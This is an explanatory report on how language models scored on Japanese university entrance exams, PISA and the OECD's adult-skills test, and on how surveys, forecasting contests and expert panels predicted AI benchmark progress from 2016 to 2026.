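GPT-5.2 earned only 15 of 60 marks on Tokyo's world-history paper, according to United Daily News' *ChatGPT Sits the Tokyo and Kyoto Exams and Outscores the Top Human*, which cites the Japanese press. The markers found that it knew the material but connected its points poorly, and it lost further marks for writing more than the question allowed. Hwang adds that the teachers saw weaknesses in choosing what to include, structuring the text and working out what the examiner wanted.

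Gemini got 80% on the paper where GPT-5.2 got 25%, and 70% in Japanese history, where Claude had the highest mark of the three. All three models came from the same period and did well in mathematics, so the 25% is better evidence about GPT-5.2 than about whether language models in general can write a history essay. It also means that a humanities total of 452 doesn't imply the same abilities in a model as in a student. A student 18 marks ahead of the best successful applicant would be very unlikely to get only a quarter of the marks on an essay paper that the university expects applicants to prepare for.

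### The Common Test of January 2026

Before the Tokyo exam, LifePrompt and Nikkei had given the models the multiple-choice national test, held on 17 and 18 January. About 500,000 students take it each year. GPT-5.2 Thinking averaged 96.9% across 15 subjects, and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 91.4%, according to GMT8 Press's *Participating in the Japanese college entrance exam and achieving good results* (2026).

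GPT-5.2 got full marks in nine subjects, including mathematics, chemistry, informatics, and politics and economics. Its lowest mark was 90%, in Japanese. bne IntelliNews' *ChatGPT breezes through Japan’s university entrance exams* (2026) also reports that ChatGPT scored 66% in 2024, 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026 on the subjects usually taken by applicants to Humanities I, the Tokyo stream that leads mainly to law. Kawaijuku estimated that a student needed 89% in 2026 for an even chance of admission to that stream.

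By 2025 o1 was already strong on the national test, which helps to explain why it could pass that year with only 38 marks for science mathematics. The national test is close to saturation, since no future model can score more than 3 points above GPT-5.2 on these subjects. The leading models still differ on the written exam, as their history marks show.

Smaller models do much worse on papers of this kind. Takami and colleagues gave Center Test science papers from the Todai project's data set to three models small enough to run on a single graphics processor. On the 2009 physics paper, the best of them got 27% of the questions right, while students had averaged 64% of the marks. Only one model reached the student average on any full paper after 1993, scoring 52% in biology in 2005. But the researchers gave the models only the text, and every physics question on four of the five papers had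 a figure. The missing figures put the models at a disadvantage, and we can't tell from these results how much of the gap comes from the models' size.

### A second test with a different winner

Nagase, which runs the Toshin cram schools, also gave the 2026 Tokyo exam to three models, on 25 and 26 February, as soon as real candidates had finished. Nagase's *Latest AI Clears the Science III Pass Level* (2026) explains that the company wanted to test the models before questions and answers spread online. It used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the last two newer than the versions LifePrompt used. Staff typed out the text of the questions and supplied only figures and tables as images, an easier format than LifePrompt's full-page images.

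All three models scored above 80% in both sciences and humanities, while the minimum for a pass is usually about 60% with the national test included. Claude came first, at nearly 90%, and GPT-5.2 came last, the reverse of the order in LifePrompt's test. The difference may be due to the newer versions of Claude and Gemini, the different markers, or both. Toshin's teachers wrote their own model answers and marking criteria on the day.

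The two tests agree more closely on how good GPT-5.2 was. If it earned about 107 of the 110 marks for the national test, in line with its 97%, its totals in LifePrompt's test imply about 90% on Tokyo's own science papers and 78% on the humanities papers, close to Toshin's result of at least 80% on each. Nagase sells AI teaching materials, so it too had a commercial reason to publish, but the two companies used different teachers and marking criteria. There is good evidence that a leading model could pass Tokyo's exam in 2026, but it is much less certain which model is best at it.

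Toshin's teachers also report that the models struggled to take information from figures. One mathematics question required candidates to draw a region of the plane, and Claude worked out the formulas for the boundary but couldn't produce the drawing. In Japanese history, candidates have to explain what old documents reveal about the period, using the terms historians use, but the models tended just to summarise the documents. They were fast, though, taking a minute or two over a history paper and less than 20 minutes over mathematics.

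GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, two months before the Tokyo papers existed, so its training data cannot have contained them. It could have learned from decades of earlier papers, but students can also study those in practice books.

### What Arai got right and wrong

Arai was right about her own approach. The programs' standard score hardly changed between 2015 and 2016, and the models that eventually passed did not build on her team's subject-by-subject solvers. She was also right to drop the 2021 date, since GPT-4, which was far more capable than any system available in 2016, failed the exam in 2024.

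Arai was wrong to think that statistical methods had so little room to improve. Part of the evidence came from her own project. In 2019, researchers from its English team used XLNet, a pretrained language model, to score 185 out of 200 on that year's Center Test English paper. The project had scored 95 in the 2016 mock. By 2025, a general model could pass the entire University of Tokyo exam, nine years after Arai gave up and four years after her original deadline.

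Arai was pessimistic because she believed that passing Tokyo's exam requires understanding what one reads, and that programs built on statistics can't acquire that understanding. Such programs have now passed, so at least one of these premises must be false. Her reading tests give some reason to doubt the first, because they suggest that pupils can get a long way through school without reading accurately. The proofs in the 2026 mathematics papers count against the second, since it is hard to see how a program could write complete arguments for new problems by matching keywords. But "understanding" is loose enough that someone could accept all the exam marks and still deny that the models understand anything.

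Satoshi Kurihara, a professor at Keio University who heads the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, thinks people and AI shouldn't compete on the same exam. In Inquirer's *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities’ entrance exams*, he compares the models to calculators, which do sums faster and more accurately than people. He thinks AI does well because it can absorb vast amounts of existing data, but that humans remain better at creating new value.

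The comparison with a calculator fits the national test better than Tokyo's own exam. A calculator applies fixed rules to a sum someone has already written down, whereas the models had to read a problem they had never seen, choose a method and write an argument that experienced teachers would accept. GPT-5.2 also did badly in world history despite knowing the facts, which is odd if its strength is supposed to be stored knowledge. Kurihara's warning against treating the model's rank like a student's is more convincing, since GPT-5.2's full marks in mathematics did not predict its poor result in history.

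Kurihara wants Japan to rethink entrance exams that concentrate on memory and calculation. Endo gave the education council more traditional advice. He said pupils should learn to pick out the main points of a long text, put their own thoughts into words, and not simply accept what an AI tells them. His advice on reading sounds much like Arai's.

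## Forecasts by surveyed researchers and paid forecasters, 2016 to 2026

Arai and the Allen Institute's staff predicted the progress of their own programs. Since 2016 other groups have collected forecasts about AI from dozens or hundreds of people at a time and compared them with what happened. Few of these forecasts are about school exams themselves. Most are about similar tasks, such as writing a history essay, or about benchmarks of exam and competition questions.

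### How the 2016 survey worked

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, worked with academics from Oxford and Yale to survey AI researchers in May and June 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team contacted 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and that 352 (21%) replied. The team offered payment for completing the survey but not for accurate forecasts.

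AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) covered 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Each respondent saw four of them, chosen at random, so only 42 people forecast the one closest to a school exam. That milestone was writing an essay for a high-school history class that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors, on a question such as how whaling affected the industrial revolution. Respondents forecast when this would be "feasible", defined as when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, so a forecast could come true without anyone building the system.

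The team used two wordings. Some respondents gave the number of years until the chance of success reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and others gave the chance of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two wordings produced different forecasts, though they should have produced the same ones. When the team asked how long it would be until there was a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, the median answer was 40 years. When they asked for the chance of this within 40 years, the median answer was 30%.

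To pool the answers, the team turned each person's three numbers into a smooth curve F(t), the chance that the task is feasible within t years. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that rise from zero towards 100% at different speeds, and picked the curve closest to the three numbers. They then averaged the curves of all n respondents, from both wordings, and took the time at which the average reached one half:

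(F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n = 0.5

If half the respondents think the chance within ten years is 80% and the other half think it is 20%, the pooled forecast is 50%, although none of them holds that view. For the history essay, the pooled forecast reached 50% at 9.6 years, or about the beginning of 2026.

### Two checks of the milestones

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Scott Alexander compared the 2016 forecasts with what AI could do by 2023 and was amazed by how good they were. By his count, the researchers had expected six milestones too early and six too late. For the history essay, he gives 2023 as both the forecast date and the year AI managed it.

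Alexander's forecast date of 2023 doesn't match the published one of 2026, and probably comes from only one wording of the question. People who had to give a number of years gave median answers for the essay of 2 years for a 10% chance, 7 for 50% (2023, counting from 2016) and 15 for 90%. By the pooled forecast, the researchers were about three years too cautious. Alexander also credits the forecast to all 352 experts, but only 42 answered the question, and only some of them saw the wording that gives 2023.

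The date when AI reached the milestone is also debatable. The medians above come from *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), a blog post by a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, who judged in February 2023 that AI had not yet reached it. One teacher had given two history essays by ChatGPT 9 out of 20 or lower. The researcher also had ChatGPT answer the whaling question, and a friend who teaches history gave the result 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high grade. The researcher later thought that GPT-4, released that March, probably met the description. The essay is the only one of the 32 milestones on which the two checks disagree, though they aren't fully independent, because Alexander commented on a draft of the post.

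The Rethink Priorities researcher also calculated a Brier score for the forecasts, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The experts scored 0.21, only a little better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Their score would have been worse if all their dates had been one and a half times as far away (0.26) or correspondingly closer (0.29), so they had the general pace about right. The score is probably somewhat unfair to the experts, because the method rounded their probabilities down.

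### The later surveys

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions and definition of an expert. Only 45 of the about 740 respondents had also taken part in 2016. The median forecast for the history essay was now 2025, and ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed. According to Alexander, ChatGPT met five milestones that the respondents had placed four to ten years away. The respondents also expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had already beaten a former champion in 2019.

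Alexander suggests that many researchers don't calculate a date. They may say "a few years away" in any year to mean that a problem is hard but not hopeless. Over the six years between the surveys, the median milestone moved three years further into the future. If he is right, the 2016 researchers succeeded partly by luck. Forecasts of human-level AI were also steady at first. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a pooled date of 2060 from a 2019 survey, compared with 2058 in 2016.

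The forecasts for the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, don't fit this pattern. In 2016 the researchers thought AI was about 34 years from matching the best entrants. In 2022 they thought it was five years away.

Grace's team widened its 2023 survey to include authors from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 people replied. The pooled forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year.

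### The Hypermind contest

Benchmark scores leave much less room for argument than milestones such as "high grades". In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a company that runs forecasting contests for money. The forecasts were of the record scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025.

Two of the benchmarks resemble exams, and Steinhardt had helped to create both. MATH consists of problems from American high-school mathematics competitions. A problem of this type might be to find the remainder when 2¹⁰⁰ is divided by 7 (it is 2, because the remainders for successive powers of 2 repeat 2, 4, 1). The test-taker has to produce an answer rather than choose from options, and only the final answer is marked. MMLU has multiple-choice questions with four options in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional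 level. Many of the questions come from real or practice exams.

Each forecaster gave a whole probability distribution for each date. Hypermind paid by a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect to earn most by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is one such rule. Somebody who believes an event has an 80% chance and reports 80% expects a penalty of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Reporting 100% instead raises the expected penalty to 0.20. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark, split among 60 to 70 people and four dates, so each forecaster earned about $20 per date on average.

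| Benchmark | Record in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% |

Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. Results on the other two benchmarks, which tested image and video recognition, were within four points of the forecasts, one above and one below.

The forecasters expected AI to score 21% on MATH in June 2023, 31% in June 2024 and 52% in June 2025. A straight line between the last two forecasts puts 50.3% at (50.3 − 31) / (52 − 31) = 0.92 of the way through the year, or around the start of June 2025. AI reached that score 2.9 years earlier. The improvement took less than one year, instead of the almost four the forecasters had expected.

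The error in percentage points is more sensitive to timing. Google announced Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on 30 June 2022, the day the question settled. If Google had waited a day, the record would still have been about 7% and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic about 2022, but the error in years would hardly have changed.

Perhaps $20 a question was too little to make people think hard, and Hypermind's website also limited how wide some distributions could be. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, who could draw any distribution they liked. They gave only about a one-in-four chance to a score above 50.3% even by 2026. Steinhardt had been surprised in 2021 that anyone expected 52% by 2025.

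### The Persuasion Tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters predicted many of the same things. Superforecasters are generalists with an unusually good record of prediction. Participants could revise their forecasts after reading each other's arguments, and the institute rewarded them for persuading others as well as for being accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what actually happened:

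| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but they too gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. The participants expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across the 38 questions settled so far, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate.

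The superforecasters' early forecasts for MATH were too low partly because they didn't know about a recent result. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, points out that in the first stage of the tournament they gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55% in 2024. The median date for these forecasts was in July 2022, just after Minerva had reached 50%. The superforecasters raised their forecasts sharply in the later stage. By the start of 2025 the record was 94.8%.

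### When forecasters expected too much

Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Metaculus, a website where users forecast for points rather than money, ran questions on the same benchmarks and another on SAT mathematics. For the question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the users' last median forecast for June 2023 was 76.3%. The result was 69.6%, below the range that contained the middle half of the users' probability.

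The shortfall depends on which results counted. The 69.6% came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. By Steinhardt's account, OpenAI's paper also described a better way of choosing among several attempted solutions, which added about 10 points, but the rules excluded it because of the data used in training. With it, the record would have been close to 80%, above the Metaculus median, and some users may have expected that figure to count. The rules also excluded programs with a calculator, because a computer can solve some competition problems by trying every possible answer. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code scored 84.3% that August.

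QuALITY has multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long, and its hard subset contains those that people tended to get wrong when they only had time to skim. Metaculus' *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (2022) closed in January 2025 with a median forecast of 80.6 from 36 forecasters, but the result was 69.7. SAT-style scoring penalises wrong answers, as the old SAT did. With four options, each wrong answer loses a third of a mark, so a model that gets a share p of the questions right and the rest wrong scores p − (1 − p)/3. The result corresponds to 77% right answers and the median forecast to 85%.

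This seems to contradict the Forecasting Research Institute, which lists QuALITY among the benchmarks where people underestimated progress. But the tournament's participants made their forecasts in 2022, whereas the Metaculus median dates from the end of the question, when its users had seen two more years of rapid improvement. By then they may have expected a record that nobody had tried to set. A record rises only if somebody tests a new model on the benchmark and publishes the score. Steinhardt noticed something similar with MMLU in 2023, when several promising methods didn't affect the outcome because nobody had formally documented their results.

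The median forecast when a question closes can make forecasters look better than they were. When Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) closed on 1 January 2025, the median was 95% and the result was 94.8%, but users had by then watched the record climb for three years. When the question opened in December 2021, Hypermind's forecasters expected about 52% by the middle of 2025.

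Reviews of the forecasting website Metaculus can have the same problem. Coefficient Giving (2023), a grant-making organisation, examined the site's AI forecasts as they stood when each question closed. It cites an earlier review of 64 questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that users expected progress sooner than it came.

In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* describes the one-hour session beforehand, in which his research group listed considerations, made estimates, discussed them and then revised them. Metaculus users' forecasts at the time were very similar but slightly higher. His forecasts were a little too high on MATH and too low on MMLU, but both results were well inside his range. The Metaculus forecasts were therefore good a year ahead, and their errors weren't all in the same direction.

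### Why forecasters missed the jump on MATH

In 2021 forecasters had only results from methods that were soon replaced. The published MATH results came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, early OpenAI models. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported that larger models did only slightly better and that, if this continued, substantial progress would require new algorithms. A forecast of 52% by 2025 already assumed a big departure from that trend.

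The new methods arrived within a year. Google trained an existing language model further on a large amount of mathematical text. It then had the model solve each problem many times, step by step, and give its most common answer. This helps because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. A correct answer that appears in only 40% of attempts can still be the most common if the other 60% are scattered over many different answers.

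Forecasters in 2021 could not have been expected to predict this combination, but they could have allowed more for surprises. Scores on LAMBADA, an older benchmark in which a program guesses the last word of a passage, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within about a year of its publication. Anyone who considered how quickly scores had risen on other new benchmarks, as well as the trend on MATH, would have had reason to give a score of 50% on MATH a serious chance.

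Unforeseen techniques explain the later misses less well. In July 2022, Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU in June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt said publicly at the time that, by his calculation, combining two published methods should give 74.2%. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%. One participant in both Hypermind and the Persuasion Tournament had stayed out of the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score months before OpenAI released it, while outsiders were still trying to predict it.

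Vague milestones affect the survey forecasts most. The history essay forecast was either exactly right or about three years too late, depending on the wording and the marker. But vagueness can't explain the error on the MATH benchmark, where the forecasters knew what they had to predict and were still almost three years out.

Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined the predictions that 421 people had made about a year ahead in a survey by the website AI Digest:

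| Benchmark | Record at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

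The second figure in some rows is the record after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which many respondents could take into account. They were forecasting only a year ahead, and the techniques behind the latest gains were already known, so extrapolation was safer than it had been in 2021. The largest error was on Cybench. Epoch AI found from respondents' comments that some hadn't extrapolated the trend, while others had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking.

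The respondents were volunteers, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. This optimism about AI progress doesn't seem to explain their accuracy, because those who expected it later did about equally well on the survey. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of experts, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark scores suggest the panel's median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

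## The OECD's expert panels on adult-skills and PISA tests

In the surveys and contests of the last section, people forecast when AI would reach a given level. In 2016 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, instead showed computer scientists the actual questions from a test for adults and asked them to judge whether the AI of the time could answer each one. They made these judgements without running any program on the test.

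The test was the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC). It measures how well people aged 16 to 65 read and handle numbers in everyday life, with questions about things like job adverts, budgets and graphs. Its reference group is the general adult population, about 250,000 of whom took it in 39 countries and economies between 2011 and 2018.

Stuart Elliott's OECD report *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (2017) describes the first exercise, from 2016. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) covers the 2021 repeat and recalculates the 2016 results to allow comparison.

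### What the experts had to judge

Eleven computer scientists met for two days in 2016 and answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each question. The 2021 panel also had 11 members, six of them from the first panel, and rated 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions online. Ernest Davis, the critic of exam benchmarks, sat on both panels.

The 2021 scale ran from 0% ("No, AI cannot do it") through 25%, 50% ("Maybe") and 75% to 100% ("Yes, AI can do it"), with a separate option for "don't know". The percentages express the expert's confidence, so a rating of 75% means that the expert thinks AI can probably do the task, not that it would succeed three times out of four.

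Nobody had built a system for PIAAC, so the OECD told the experts to assume that a research team had a year and $1 million to adapt existing techniques. The team would build one system for all the literacy questions and another for all the numeracy questions. Ten days after the survey, the experts discussed the results for four hours and could then change their ratings. This approach, the Delphi method, is meant to bring experts closer to agreement, but none of the 11 changed a rating.

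For its main result, the OECD counted experts' answers of 75% and 100% as yes, counted 0% and 25% as no, and ignored "maybe" and "don't know". It labelled a question solvable if more experts said yes than no, and dropped questions that tied. AI's estimated score is the share of the remaining questions labelled solvable.

### Literacy: from an average adult to a good reader

PIAAC sorts both questions and people into levels. Someone in the middle of Level 3 has about a 67% chance of answering a Level 3 question correctly. The table compares the panels' estimates for literacy with the performance of an average adult:

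| Difficulty of question | AI in 2016 | AI in 2021 | Average adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and below | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Level 2 | 71% | 93% | 68% |
| Level 3 | 48% | 68% | 43% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| Whole test | 55% | 80% | 50% |

The 2016 estimates were close to the average adult's results at every level. By 2021 the overall estimate was between the scores of Level 3 adults (67%) and Level 4 adults (86%). Only 10% of adults in the participating OECD countries read above Level 3, so the OECD concluded that AI could outperform a large part of the population.

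Among the six experts who took part both times, the estimate went up even more, from 48% to 85%, so the change in the panel's membership doesn't explain the overall rise. The OECD attributes the rise to pretrained language models such as BERT, which had also produced most of Aristo's improvement on school science. The jump from 20% to 70% on the hardest questions is less certain, because the experts reached a majority view on only ten of them in 2021.

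The comparison with adults also mixes two kinds of measure. An adult's 67% is the share of questions that person would be expected to get right, while AI's 80% is the share that most experts with a definite view thought it could answer. A question with six votes for and five against therefore counts as a certain success. A real system that could usually answer such questions would still get some wrong and score lower.

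### Why numeracy divided the experts

The 2021 exercise put AI at 66% on numeracy, compared with 57% for an average adult. The AI figure was 14 percentage points lower than the 2016 estimate. Taken literally, the two estimates mean that AI became worse at everyday mathematics in five years, which the OECD calls implausible.

The experts behind this result disagreed sharply. Of the 15 who eventually rated numeracy, five gave AI average ratings between 0 and 20%, and four gave it between 80 and 100%. One question they argued about shows a logbook of a saleswoman's work trips and asks how much her employer owes her for the last one. The answer is the number of miles times the rate per mile, plus a fixed daily allowance. Some experts thought a team could solve it by training an existing question-answering system on enough similar tables. Others agreed but rated AI lower on the question, because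 they thought it would take far more work to build a single system that could also handle all the test's maps, graphs and photographs.

The instructions specified a single system, but some experts still judged each question as a separate problem. This affected the literacy ratings less, because the literacy questions were more alike and resembled benchmarks the experts already knew. Vasile Rus, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, lowered his average numeracy rating from 70% in 2016 to 2% in 2021 because, he explained, he now had a more general system in mind. Four of the other five returning experts raised their ratings, including Davis, who went from 19% to 48%.

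The OECD then recruited four specialists in mathematical AI, including Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of the MATH benchmark. They received sample questions and clearer instructions, and had to describe the system they were imagining. They gave their ratings in September 2022, after Google's Minerva had scored much higher on MATH than earlier models, and they still disagreed. They understood the task in the same way, but three assumed that AI would improve enough to pass during the imaginary year of preparation, while the fourth rated the techniques as they stood. All four agreed that AI could not yet pass the numeracy test but soon would.

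Some questions also tested AI on something other than numeracy. One involved counting the bottles in a picture of packaged bottles, which is easy for most adults. The experts gave AI their lowest rating on it because the packaging made many bottles unrecognisable to a machine, although the counting was simple. Problems like this may be why they expected AI to do slightly worse on the easiest numeracy questions (67%) than on Level 2 questions (75%). Davis had made a similar point about school exams.

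### How the pooling rule changes the headline

When experts are this divided, the estimate depends heavily on how their ratings are combined. In this invented example, five experts rate four questions:

| Question | Ratings (%) | Simple majority | Two-thirds majority | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 100, 100, 0, 0 | yes | no agreement | 60% |
| 2 | 100, 100, 75, 25, 0 | yes | no agreement | 60% |
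| 3 | 100, 75, 50, 50, 0 | yes | yes | 55% |
| 4 | 100, 75, 0, 0, 0 | no | no agreement | 35% |
| Estimated score | | 75% | 100% | 52.5% |

The same ratings can produce a headline figure of 52.5%, 75% or 100%. The stricter rule gives the highest figure because it excludes every question except the third, on which two experts said "maybe" and two of the other three said yes.

In the experts' actual ratings, requiring a two-thirds majority raised AI's estimated score on the hardest literacy questions from 70% to 86%, but left only seven of those questions. In numeracy, 18 of the 56 questions reached that majority, too few to say much about AI. The OECD also tried counting "maybe" as half a yes and giving less weight to ratings from experts who were unsure. Together, these changes raised the literacy estimate from 80% to 83% and the numeracy estimate from 66% to 73%.

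Elliott's original report averaged the ratings, so its figures for 2016 differ from those above. Averaging uses everyone's opinion but, as with the pooled survey forecasts, it can produce a middling figure that few experts believe. For numeracy, the size of the majority is more informative than any of these totals. On average, only 62% of the experts with a definite view were in the majority, compared with 78% for literacy.

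### The forecasts for 2026

Both panels also made forecasts for 2026. Three members of the 2016 panel, including Davis, expected AI to be able to answer 80% of the hardest literacy questions and 40% of the hardest numeracy questions. Their numeracy forecast was lower than the whole panel's estimate for AI in 2016. In the 2021 exercise, the majority expected AI to be able to answer every question in both subjects by 2026. The four specialists, who each gave a single rating for the whole numeracy test, expected the same.

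A forecast of 100% means only that more experts said yes than no on each question, which leaves room for a lot of doubt. The OECD asked for ratings rather than a prediction with resolution criteria (written rules for settling it), so it is hard to say exactly what would count as success.

The best evidence for 2026 is indirect and comes from GPT-5.2's near-perfect marks on Japan's Common Test that January. A university entrance test demands much more mathematics than PIAAC, so the 2021 forecast was probably close to right, and the 40% from 2016 looks far too low. The forecast's "every question" is harder to defend. Leading models still had trouble with figures in Toshin's test, and many PIAAC numeracy questions depend on pictures, graphs or maps, so a high mark on a school exam doesn't show whether a model would count the bottles correctly.

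### GPT models on PISA questions

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about two months after the specialists had given their ratings. It was now possible to give a general model the questions and mark its answers. The OECD did this with questions from PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, which tests 15-year-olds around the world. The OECD's *Putting AI to the test* gives the mathematics results, and the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills* the other two subjects:

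| Subject | GPT-3.5, November 2022 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Average student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 73% | 85% | below both models |
| Science | 66% | 84% | below both models |
| Mathematics | 35% | 40% | 51% |

The panels had also judged AI to be better at reading than at mathematics. But they had rated it above the average adult in numeracy, and more than a year later GPT-4 was still behind the average 15-year-old in mathematics. This doesn't prove the panels wrong, since PISA is a different test and nobody had spent $1 million preparing GPT-4 for it.

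The results of the direct test are also uncertain. In *ChatGPT and PISA*, Andreas Schleicher, who heads the OECD's education directorate, gave different figures for mathematics, 28% followed by 46%. He dates the first to March 2022, which must be a mistake because ChatGPT did not exist then. The models improved by 18 points by his figures, but by only 5 by the later publication's. The OECD wrote that AI was "quickly catching up" with students in mathematics, which is fair for an 18-point gain but generous for a 5-point one. The PISA questions were also public, so some may have been in the models' training data.

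These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and the student scores they are compared with have since fallen. The OECD (2026) reports that average reading and mathematics scores in the 2025 round of PISA, which tested 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies, were the lowest the programme has recorded. Reading scores in OECD countries had fallen by 28 points since 2015, equivalent to about a year and a half of learning, so a model whose performance stayed the same over that decade would have improved relative to the average student.

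### When to ask experts and when to run the test

The OECD tried a third panel in 2022, using PISA science questions and a much larger group of experts. Its *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) acknowledges that relying on expert judgement alone is difficult, and says the next phase would combine it with direct measures of AI performance.

That phase led to the AI Capability Indicators, which the OECD (2025) released on 3 June 2025 after more than 50 experts had worked on them over five years. The OECD describes the indicators as a beta version covering nine human abilities, from language to manipulating objects. Bortolaso's (2025) summary, *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*, lists ten, including consciousness, and explains that each has a five-level scale running from basic performance to human-equivalent and beyond. The OECD has since matched the indicators to the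 demands of different occupations, and Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative work came closest to what AI can do now. A single exam score could not support such a comparison, because most jobs require several kinds of skill.

Expert ratings made sense in 2016, when no general system could attempt all of PIAAC. They are still useful for tasks that are expensive to stage, such as the nursing tasks the OECD has also asked experts to judge. They are also useful for forecasts, because future systems can't be tested yet. Experts can also explain why a question is hard for a machine, as they did with the bottles.

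Once a model can take the test, testing it directly is usually better than asking experts to rate what AI can do. The numeracy ratings took two rounds, from December 2021 to September 2022, and still depended on what each expert imagined. A direct test produces specific answers from a named model, and other researchers can repeat it if they know the questions, the instructions and the marking rules. With those details, they can also trace a discrepancy like the one between the OECD's two sets of mathematics figures.

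The panels had to estimate what current techniques could achieve, and a direct score can still understate that. GPT-4's 40% on PISA mathematics came from the general model. The same year, versions with further training in mathematics or the ability to run code scored far higher on the much harder MATH benchmark. Anyone relying only on the PISA result in 2023 would have badly underestimated how soon AI would overtake students in mathematics.

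## Two forecasts with written terms: SAT mathematics on Metaculus and Caplan's wager

The OECD's experts gave no resolution criteria for their 2026 forecasts, so nobody can score the forecasts exactly. Metaculus questions normally include criteria, and people who bet money against each other have even more reason to write them. A Metaculus question on SAT mathematics and an economist's $500 bet on his own midterms show how much a forecast's result depends on its wording.

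### "Credibly well" on the SAT

Metaculus asked whether an AI system would "do credibly well on a full math SAT" by 2025. The 394 forecasters together gave it a 70% chance, with the middle half of their forecasts between 62% and 80%. By December 2024, Metaculus had closed the question to new predictions but had not yet resolved it.

Without an answer, nobody can tell whether 70% was a good forecast. Its Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.3² = 0.09 if the answer is yes and 0.7² = 0.49 if it is no.

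GPT-4's 700 out of 800 in 2023 suggests that the answer should be yes. The word "full" in the title rules out a system like GeoS, which could only attempt the geometry. "Credibly well" is vaguer and could mean an average mark or one that would impress a selective university, so the answer depends on the threshold in the terms.

A precise number makes a question easier to settle, but someone still has to resolve it. Metaculus resolved its question about the best MATH score by 2025. Another of its MATH questions, also with a numerical answer, was due for resolution on 29 August 2025 and was still unresolved after that date.

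### One of four tests for "weakly general" AI

SAT mathematics also appears in one of the best-known forecasting questions about AI. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus users for a date. An early version had a grander title, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, and explained that general intelligence is hard to define, so the question would rely on established benchmarks. A single system had to pass four tests:

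- a Turing test of the type used for the silver award in the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots
- at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which are short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- the 75th percentile on the full mathematics section of an SAT from about 2015 to 2020
- exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

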